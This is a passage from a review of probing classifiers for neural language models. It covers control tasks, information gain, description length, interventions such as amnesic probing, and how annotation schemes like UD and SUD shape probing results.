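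They propose comparing the representation with a deliberately impoverished version of it. A *control function* $c$ replaces the contextual vector with something simpler, in their experiments a static embedding of the same word. The *gain* is the information lost in the replacement:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT over static fastText embeddings in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText reduced it to 0.39, for a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4%. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On labels for dependency links it did better in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, yet the estimate for Turkish parts of speech was −0.13 bits. Even the best of the 50 probes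 trained for each estimate missed some information, so the measured values reflect both how much information there is and how easily a probe can extract it. The paper ends by urging the field to define *ease of extraction*, which it does not attempt itself.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks because these give each word one fixed label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing is part of knowing a language. They also dispute an example from Hewitt and Liang, whose nonlinear probe often mislabelled names ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang thought the probe was powerful enough to combine features misleadingly. Pimentel and colleagues see the errors as a reason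 to use a still better probe, since the more complex probes were more accurate overall.

### Are the two controls the same?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang with Pimentel and colleagues' own mathematics. They rearranged the terms to show what determines a probe's loss:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

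The loss can be low because the representation contains a lot of information about $T$, which makes $I(T;R)$ large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL term small. So it makes sense to ask which of the two explains a good score.

They then measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy and compared it with the gain. Each criterion estimates the mutual information with an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. If the randomization is perfect, the two errors differ only by terms that do not matter for choosing a probe, so both criteria should lead to nearly the same choice.

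The practical evidence does not fully support Belinkov's report that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent in theory and in practice. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the *same* criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. But that mostly shows how much the rankings depend on the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy. They do not report the correlation between the two criteria when both use cross-entropy, which would test the derivation directly.

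The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design they are not, because each word always gets the same label, so a representation that identifies the word also determines its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption after finding that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. A high control score may therefore mean that the word is easy to read from the representation, not that the probe can memorise many labels.

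### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so accurate and confident predictions require few bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so the total must account for that too. This total is the *description length*, which Voita and Titov calculate in two ways.

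The *variational code* sends the probe explicitly:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is a representation and $y_i$ is its label. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights $\theta$, where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand and $\beta$ is the one Alice arrives at by training. Weights that need little precision take few bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels. In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block, so the probe itself is never sent. If the pattern is hard to learn, the early predictions are poor and the code gets long.

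They tested this on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers, known to have low selectivity. On the static word embeddings below ELMo's LSTM layers, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. But the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random labels and only 163 for the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, the gap widened to 470 against 85. Across ten probe settings on the static embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length was also less sensitive to the random seed, which could change whether the first or second LSTM layer had the higher accuracy.

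Description length can also mislead. Voita and Titov compared trained and randomly initialized versions of ELMo on seven tasks, and the trained version nearly always had a shorter code. One exception was the second layer on coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), where the trained model's variational code was longer (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), although its online code was shorter (55 against 65). The variational result also depends on the distribution $\alpha$. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can choose an $\alpha$ that favours one probe over another.

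Their own solution is to stop looking for a single best level of complexity. They show that both extremes lead to absurd results: probing becomes ordinary research on part-of-speech tagging if only accuracy counts, and a *one-hot* vector is the best representation, ahead of BERT, if only simplicity counts. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position assigned to the word and zeros everywhere else. A very simple probe can use little besides the identity of the word, which is the most useful clue for a task such as part-of-speech tagging.

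*Pareto Probing* trains probes across a range of complexities and plots accuracy against complexity for each representation. One measure of complexity for a linear probe is the rank of its weight matrix, and another is how well the probe can memorize shuffled labels. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the curve of such probes shows the best accuracy reached with a representation at each level of complexity. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, but the paper advises against reporting that number alone and also calls for harder tasks. When the probes had to produce whole parse trees, contextual representations such as BERT's did far better than static ones, a gap that word-by-word tasks had largely hidden.

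A few methods don't train a probe. Some researchers score each pair of words, for example by attention weight or the distance between their vectors, and use a standard algorithm to find the best tree from these scores. Others check whether sentences with similar syntax have similar representations. Belinkov regards these methods as probes without parameters, which cannot memorize labels because they involve no training. He adds, however, that one might have to count the complexity of the tree-finding algorithm.

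### Belinkov's advice, and recent practice

Belinkov concludes that probing cannot easily support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but that with good controls it can show how extractable a property is from one representation compared with another. He advises researchers to:

- state the original model, task and dataset, and the probe, its task and its dataset
- set lower and upper bounds for the score
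- add a control task for properties of words, or a control dataset for properties of sentences
- measure the complexity of the probe if the question is how easy a property is to extract
- report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity when proposing a new kind of probe
- perform an intervention if the question is whether the original model uses the property
- use a probe without parameters where possible.

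He does not expect every study to do all of this, and says the choice depends on the study's goal. That is sensible, but it also lets a researcher skip a control by setting a modest goal.

At least some recent work on large language models follows the advice on controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict which states will work when patched, that is, copied into another run of the model, so their labels come from an intervention. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

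The study adapts Hewitt and Liang's method, using positions in place of words. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 for guessing). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must detect something besides position. This also partly answers Belinkov's doubt about control tasks beyond single words, by showing that they need a shortcut that many examples share.

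Control tasks have become textbook material, but descriptions of them can omit how the random labels are assigned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, recommends selectivity as a check on probes and describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Hewitt and Liang assigned them to words, so that every occurrence of a word had the same label. If a researcher instead draws a new label for every occurrence, nothing the probe memorizes in training will help it on the test data. It will score at chance on the control task however much it can memorize, and any accurate probe will look selective.

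## Properties that can be decoded but are not used

A probe receives only the frozen model's representation $f_l(x)$ and the labels for the property $z$, so deleting every layer above $l$ would not change the probing score. The score therefore measures a correlation between the representation and the property, and it cannot show whether the rest of the model uses that property.

A decodable property counts as *used* only if removing or changing it in the representation alters the original model's output. Suppose a probe can predict from a film-review classifier's vectors whether a review is in the past tense. If a researcher changes the tense information in those vectors and every classification stays the same, tense is decodable but the classifier does not use it.

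### The objection in the surveys

When Belinkov and Glass gave their warning in 2018, they added that the field might lack a measure of how encoding a property affects the system's output. Rogers and colleagues repeated the objection for BERT in 2020, quoting a warning by Tenney and colleagues that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They noted that far fewer papers had studied which knowledge BERT uses to make predictions, and listed this among the most promising directions for research.

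Belinkov's survey of probing has a subsection on this objection. He calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, and says that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. For evidence, Belinkov and Glass had relied mostly on comparisons between probing scores and translation quality in 2018, but Belinkov could later cite several studies that intervened in the representations themselves.

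### Probe scores and translation quality

The English sentence "He made dinner" is translated into Spanish with "hizo" if he finished and "hacía" if he was in the middle of making it. French makes the same distinction with two past tenses, the *passé composé* and the *imparfait*. Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, tested whether a neural translation system represents this distinction. They ran short English sentences from film subtitles through the system's encoder, labelled each with the past tense used in its reference translation, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the encoder's vectors.

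On 2,000 test sentences, the probe predicted the right French tense 90.95% of the time, but only 79.05% of the system's translations had the same tense as the reference. For Spanish, the figures were 87.05% and 57.70%. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that part of the information is lost during decoding. Belinkov and Glass made this their first example of information that a network captures but does not necessarily use.

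In French, the gap between the probe's 91% and the translations' 79% is weak evidence that the decoder does not use everything the encoder provides. The system swapped one of the two tenses for the other in only 143 of the 2,000 sentences. The other 276 mismatches must have had another cause, such as a third tense or a verb form that the automatic check did not recognise. Without them, the translations match the reference in 1,581 of 1,724 cases, or 91.7%, slightly more often than the probe does. The same calculation for Spanish gives 87.3%, about the same as the probe. Vanmassenhove and colleagues noticed that the Spanish translations often contained a third past tense, an error the probe could not make because it had only two labels to choose from. The excluded sentences may have been harder than the rest, so these figures do not prove that the decoder uses everything the encoder provides.

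The other example in the 2018 survey compares systems. In *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, Cífka and Bojar (2018) built translation models that compress the source sentence into a fixed-size vector. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and tested the vectors on 17 classification and similarity tasks and on grouping paraphrases. For the English-Czech models, scores on these tests had an average correlation of −0.57 with BLEU, so models that translated better tended to have worse sentence vectors. The pattern was weaker for German.

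Belinkov and Glass took this to suggest that good translation systems may not be learning certain sentence meanings, but the design of the models offers another explanation. The better Czech models built the vector from several weighted averages of the encoder's states, and each average tended to cover a different stretch of the sentence. Moving a phrase from the start of a sentence to the end therefore moved it to another part of the vector, which makes paraphrases hard to match even if no information is missing. Most of the tests also covered whole tasks, such as judging sentiment, so they cannot show whether a model uses a particular property.

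Comparing a probe and a network on the same words gives more convincing evidence that the network fails to use information that can be decoded. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), an LSTM had to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Even when the LSTM chose the wrong suffix, a probe could largely recover the information needed for the right one from the network's state.

### Training on data where the property is useless

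In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a network encodes a property that cannot help with its task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

They made a *control dataset* for each property by keeping only examples with the same value of that property. For tense, they took the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense therefore cannot help distinguish the three answers. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained identical networks on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size. They then probed both kinds of network on separate data that included both values of each property.

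The table gives the results for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varies in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

The probe's scores are almost the same whether or not the property could have been useful. Most of the information came from the pre-trained word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same LSTM with random embeddings and trained it on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Even then the scores stayed above 50%, and training on a control dataset barely changed them.

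They also built an artificial task to rule out any hidden use for the property. A network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, always after the first position, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less well but did the main task equally well, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information the task does not require.

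The experiments on real sentences are not perfectly controlled. The rules for finding past-tense verbs agreed with the probing benchmark's labels in only 89.37% of cases, so some other tenses probably remained in the control data. More importantly, Ravichander and colleagues did not alter the property inside the trained networks to see whether the output changed, so their results leave open whether a particular network uses a property its task does not require. They did show that networks encode such properties, which means that decoding a property does not establish that the task requires it.

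### Layers that help although a probe finds little in them

The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept the first $k$ layers of BERT-base, replaced the weights of all later layers with random ones, and fine-tuned the whole network on a new task. They varied $k$ from 0 to 12 and used three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical.

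Probes for these tasks scored near chance on each of the first six layers, but keeping those layers and randomizing the rest improved the fine-tuned model a great deal. Fine-tuning starts from a layer's parameters, which can be a good starting point even if a probe cannot decode the answer from the layer's current output. The order of the layers also mattered, since average performance dropped to little more than that of a network with random weights when Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained layers before fine-tuning.

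With 500 training examples instead of 5,000 or 50,000, the layers that helped most were much closer to the ones with high probing scores. Probing may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do after a little further training than after a lot of it. All these results are about what a model can learn to do, not what a finished model uses.

### Pushing a representation towards the right answer

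To test use directly, researchers have to intervene. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe's own errors to do so. They studied an LSTM language model and the agreement of verbs with their subjects, and worked as follows:

1. Train probes to predict from the hidden states and memory cells whether the main verb will be singular or plural.
2. Let the LSTM read a new sentence up to its subject, and stop.
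3. Apply the probe and compute its error $L$ against the correct number.
4. Move the state $h$ slightly in the direction that reduces this error, $h' = h - \eta\,\partial L/\partial h$, with $\eta = 0.5$.
5. Let the LSTM read on from $h'$, and check whether it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

Giulianelli and colleagues intervened just after the subject because an earlier analysis had shown that, in sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, probes were already less accurate at the subject, well before any misleading noun. The intervention had a lasting effect. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered model slightly preferred "suggest", while the altered one clearly preferred "suggests". Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical but meaningless ones. They concluded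 that their probes pick up features the LSTM uses.

This is the right kind of evidence, but there is little of it. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, so the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences means 35 correct instead of 32. The nonsense sentences provide stronger evidence, with 279 correct out of 369 instead of 261. Belinkov and Glass objected that the study did not report the effect on the model's overall quality. Giulianelli and colleagues do say they checked this on a small corpus and found no strong differences, but they print the figures for only one sentence. They did not try pushes of the same size in random directions. Random pushes seem unlikely to correct verbs systematically, but the comparison would have shown how much the effect depended on the direction.

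### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information instead of correcting it. They reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

They used *iterative nullspace projection*. They trained a linear probe with weight matrix $W$ to predict the property, then projected every representation onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors for which the probe's output is zero. For example, if a probe uses only the first number of the vector (3, 4), the projection turns it into (0, 4). The property may still be predictable from other directions, so they trained a new probe on the projected vectors, projected again, and repeated this until a probe scored at most one point higher than always guessing the most common label. Removing 12 coarse parts of speech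 took 22 rounds and deleted 264 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. BERT's output layer then predicted words from the reduced vectors.

Removing 264 directions could lower BERT's accuracy whatever information they contain. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if removing it lowered accuracy more. They ran the experiment once with the word BERT had to predict visible, as is usual in probing studies, and once with it masked, as in most of BERT's training. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of visible words and 57% of masked ones. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

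| Property | Probe accuracy, visible words (%) | Visible words: random removal (%) | Visible words: property removed (%) | Hidden words: random removal (%) | Hidden words: property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 24.69 | 6.01 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 54.55 | 33.28 |
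| Named entities | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 56.88 | 48.39 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 57.46 | 56.89 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 57.27 | 56.19 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy on visible words by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. Most of the harm was to predictions of function words. Among hidden words, accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78.01% to 4.28%, but accuracy on nouns dropped only from 42.91% to 34.26%. For example, the altered model predicted "rotate" where the original had predicted "and".

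By contrast, phrase boundaries are the study's main example of a property that can be decoded but is not used, though this holds only under narrow conditions. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's prediction of visible words. BERT needs little grammatical information to predict a word that is already in its input. When the words were hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT did appear to make some use of it. These figures also cover only removal from the last layer, so they show only what the output layer uses. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removal from the middle layers had the largest effect on the prediction of hidden words.

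The experiment on hidden words is uninformative for dependency labels. The procedure removed 820 directions from a space with 768 dimensions, so nothing remained, and removing random directions did exactly the same damage.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy is not correlated with the importance of a property to BERT. Their rank correlation is close to zero, but it uses raw accuracies on tasks of very different difficulty. Always guessing the most common label scores 86.09% on named entities and 11.44% on dependency labels. If this baseline is subtracted from each probe's score, the rank correlation with the loss on visible words is 0.77. Six properties are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study removed more directions for properties with more labels, which inflates the correlation. Still, the study is much better evidence that individual decodable properties can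 go unused than that probing scores are unrelated to use.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Belinkov presents these two studies as reaching contrary conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes can identify features a model uses, while Elazar and colleagues found that probes do not always do so. Both findings can be true, and Elazar and colleagues' own results on parts of speech support the LSTM study by Giulianelli and colleagues.

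The two studies differ in emphasis largely because they chose different properties and tests. Giulianelli and colleagues tested grammatical number, which a model must track to choose between "suggest" and "suggests", on sentences built around that choice. Elazar and colleagues took six properties from annotated corpora and measured their effect on predicting words in general, where a property such as the end of a phrase may rarely matter.

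The interventions also test different things. Pushing a state towards "singular" shows that later steps of the LSTM respond to that direction, while deleting a direction tests whether the model needs it. A model could respond to a signal that it does not need, for instance because it stores the same information twice, and then a push would change the output but a deletion might not.

Rogers and colleagues cite the amnesic study for its finding that language modelling relies on parts of speech. Belinkov instead cites its finding that removing a property with a high probing score need not greatly reduce performance.

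### Correlated properties

Removing one property can also remove others that tend to occur with it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with political texts. A liberal commentator may use more negative adjectives about a conservative politician, so the effect of the adjectives on a classifier's output is hard to separate from the effect of the politician. In causal inference, the politician is called a *confounder*.

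Feder and colleagues specify which properties to protect as well as which one to remove. They continue training BERT with two additional objectives. One penalizes representations from which a classifier can still predict the adjectives, and the other rewards representations from which a classifier can predict the politician. They estimate the effect by adding up the absolute differences between the average class probabilities with and without this treatment. If the averages change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), for example, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They also built datasets with altered versions of each text to check their estimates against the true effect. According to Belinkov, the estimates were accurate. Feder and colleagues report that iterative projection, which does not protect any properties, tends to overestimate effects.

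The drawback is that continued training produces a different model. Elazar and colleagues had rejected adversarial training because they wanted to know how the original BERT behaves, and because earlier work had found that such training does not remove all of the information. Feder and colleagues' method is better suited to measuring how much a concept matters to a classifier built on BERT than to explaining how a given, finished network works.

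### Evidence that decodability predicts use

Belinkov cites one contrary study, in which Lovering, Jha and colleagues found in 2021 that the more easily a probe can extract a property, the more a model's predictions tend to be consistent with it. They measured ease of extraction by description length rather than accuracy.

This is compatible with the results from the control datasets. A network can pick up a useless property by accident, and ease of extraction can still help predict which of several useful properties a model will come to rely on. Tamkin and colleagues' results with 500 examples fit this account, because a model with little new data has to rely on what is already easy to extract. A probing score is therefore a reasonable first guess about whether a model uses a property, and an intervention can test that guess.

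### How reliable is removal?

An intervention can mislead by deleting too little or too much. If some information about the property remains, the model may keep using it, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the property does not matter. If the intervention also removes other information, the output will suffer from that loss, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the property matters.

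Elazar and colleagues found signs of both incomplete and excessive removal. Their projection removes only information that a linear probe can decode. When they removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers could still predict them, with accuracy within 6 to 13 points of its usual level. To test for excessive removal, they gave the missing labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but for dependency labels it reached only 73.78%, compared with 94.12% originally, so the projection must have removed other information too.

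In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe is likely to rely partly on features unrelated to the concept it is meant to detect, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. A method that deletes whatever the probe relies on will therefore delete some of the wrong features and may leave part of the concept in place. In the worst case, it deletes everything the model needs for its task. This applies to both adversarial removal and projection, so training the probe better does not fully solve the problem.

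In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues scored intervention methods on how thoroughly they changed the target property and how little they disturbed others. Every method they tested traded one off against the other. Nonlinear interventions nearly always had the better balance, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on the model's output. If a crude linear deletion has a small effect, the reason may therefore be that the intervention was poor, rather than that the model doesn't use the property.

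Side effects are harder to spot when a model writes whole passages. Many studies let the altered model produce its most likely text, but this does not show how a particular sentence would have changed under the intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) solves this by separating the model's probabilities from the random draws that pick each word. It reconstructs draws that could have led to the original sentence and reuses them in the altered model, so that any difference comes from the intervention. Tests with this method found that common interventions changed considerably more of the text than intended.

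### From probing to steering

Researchers often test a direction in a large language model by adding it to the model's internal values while it writes, which they call *steering*. If a probe has found the direction that the model uses for a concept, adding it should bring the concept into the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared detection and steering in *AxBench* (2025), using Google's open Gemma 2 models. Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting whether a concept was present, but among the weakest at steering. A simpler direction, the difference between the average representations of texts with and without the concept, detected concepts about as well and steered better, though not as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

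This is probably because a probe has to separate two groups of examples and can use any feature that differs between them. The direction that best separates the groups may not be the direction along which the model's activations change from one group to the other. Two directions can therefore be equally good for decoding but have very different effects on the output.

One way around the problem is to intervene first and probe afterwards, as in the 2026 study of step-by-step reasoning in LLaMA and Qwen models. Its probes predict an effect on the model's output, but they do not show which part of a state produces that effect.

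## Linguistic categories as the targets of probing

A probe learns from labelled examples, so before the experiment a researcher has to choose a category, such as the subject of a verb, and an annotation scheme with rules for applying it. Linguists devised these schemes and disagree about many of the details. Most interventions are also limited to categories chosen in advance. Elazar and colleagues, for example, could remove part-of-speech information from BERT's representations only because annotators had already labelled parts of speech in text.

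Belinkov counts the reliance on predefined properties among the shortcomings of probing. Researchers are limited to properties with annotated datasets, which often exist only in English. They also have to decide in advance which properties are likely to matter for the model's task, which can bias their conclusions. If a model sorts words in a way that no linguist has named, an ordinary probe will not reveal it.

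### Two trees for one sentence

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its *head*. How to choose the head depends on the *linguistic formalism*, the particular scheme for annotating language. Universal Dependencies (UD), a common choice in probing studies, links content words such as nouns and verbs directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries. The two schemes assign these heads in "The dog chased the cat from the room":

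| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog |
| dog | chased | chased |
| chased | (root) | (root) |
| the | cat | cat |
| cat | chased | chased |
| from | **room** | **chased** |
| the | room | room |
| room | **chased** | **from** |

UD treats "from" as a marker on "room", much like a case ending. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) gives the Finnish version of this sentence, where the single word *huoneesta* means "from the room". UD can therefore link the verb to the noun in both languages, while SUD is designed to show the difference. If the verb were "has chased", the root would be "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD.

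A probe that reproduced the UD tree perfectly would score only 75% against the SUD tree, with six of the eight heads correct. The SUD tree is also taller, with a longest path from the root of three links (chased, from, room, the), compared with two in the UD tree.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's vectors contain whole trees of this kind. Their *structural probe* predicts the number of links between any two words in the tree from the distance between the words' vectors. Since the vectors also hold much other information, the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$, which it learns:

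$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^T \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squares of the numbers in $B(h_i - h_j)$. If this vector is (0.6, 0.8) for "chased" and "room", the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the probe places the words one link apart, as in UD. If the vector is (1, 1), the squared distance is 2, as in SUD.

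Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the gap between these squared distances and the true number of links $d_T$, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence $s$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Squared distances worked better in practice than plain ones. One reason they suit trees is that if every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words $k$ links apart have a squared distance of $k$, by Pythagoras' theorem.

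Hewitt and Manning draw a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, so a second probe learns a matrix that transforms each word's vector so that its squared length matches the word's depth in the tree. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

On English news text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the undirected links from the best layer of BERT-large and 77.0% from ELMo. It recovered 59.8% when an untrained LSTM processed ELMo's static word embeddings, while linking each word to its neighbour gives 48.9%. The probe's accuracy stopped rising once the transformed space had 64 to 128 dimensions.

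The annotations followed another scheme, Stanford Dependencies. Hewitt and Manning argue that predicting distances rather than heads lets a representation "disagree" with the scheme about, for example, the head of a prepositional phrase. This is only partly true, because the distance between "chased" and "room" is 1 in UD and 2 in SUD, and $B$ has to learn one or the other. However, the two trees share six of their seven links if one ignores direction, so a model could score well under both schemes. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, Hewitt calls the results "human-like parse trees", though more exactly they resemble trees drawn by people who followed a particular manual.

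### Two dependency schemes in thirteen languages

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on UD and SUD versions of the same sentences in 13 languages. They probed multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language, combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees, and counted how many words had the right head.

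UD trees were easier to recover in most languages. Their mean advantage was 4 percentage points with a weighted average of BERT's layers. For Italian and Japanese, the advantage exceeded 10 points in some layers. The exceptions were Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, where SUD was ahead in some layers. The result for Turkish is unclear because the paper also gives BERT scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD.

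Tree height accounts for much of this. SUD trees are taller on average (5.91 links against 4.20), but the difference is large in Japanese (8.18 against 4.40) and small in Turkish (3.37 against 3.01), which relies more on word endings than on separate function words. Across languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD correlated with UD's advantage at 0.82.

It is therefore doubtful that BERT's vectors are organised according to UD. The probe may be worse at recovering tall trees. To test whether SUD is harder to learn in general, Kulmizev and colleagues trained ordinary parsers on both schemes. The parsers got 89.9% of heads right for UD and 89.6% for SUD, which is not a significant difference. But these parsers could adjust BERT itself, while the probe could only apply a linear transformation to frozen vectors, so tall trees may still be a special problem for the probe. Kulmizev and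 Nivre later attributed the preferences to an interaction between tree shape, the choice of probe, word segmentation and morphology.

### Three inventories of semantic roles

The choice of scheme can also change where in a model a property seems to be. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. PropBank uses a few numbered roles and is close to syntax. VerbNet has about 30 roles with general definitions and groups verbs into classes by their grammatical behaviour. FrameNet groups verbs by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. The same sentences had all three kinds of label, so differences in the text could not affect the comparison.

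| Scheme | Role of "Mary" in "Mary bought a book" | Labels, English / German | Probe accuracy, English / German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | 5 / 10 | 96 / 71 |
| VerbNet | Agent | 23 / 29 | 94 / 73 |
| FrameNet | Buyer | 189 / 300 | 92 / 59 |

The accuracies are hard to compare because the number of labels differs so much, and the German corpus has less than a quarter as many labelled roles as the English one. Kuznetsov and Gurevych were more interested in the layers. Their linear probe received a weighted average of the vectors from all layers of multilingual BERT and learned separate weights for the verb and the participant. A high weight means that a layer was useful to the probe.

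For the participant, the probe used roughly the same layers under all three schemes as a probe for dependency labels did. For the verb, it used those layers again under English PropBank, but under VerbNet and FrameNet it used lower layers, which were also used for identifying words. This makes sense because assigning a role such as Buyer requires identifying the verb's group first. A researcher who had used only PropBank might have concluded that BERT handles semantic roles along with syntax.

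Probing results for German PropBank resembled those for FrameNet, although German PropBank has numbered labels like those of English PropBank. The German labels came from a semi-automatic conversion of a FrameNet corpus and were consistent only within each FrameNet situation. So even the name of the scheme does not fully specify what a probe learns.

### Syntax without meaning

A probe trained on syntactic labels may also rely on the meanings of words. In "The dog chased the cat", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences annotated with Universal Dependencies (UD) trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the same grammatical form,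 so the correct trees stayed the same.

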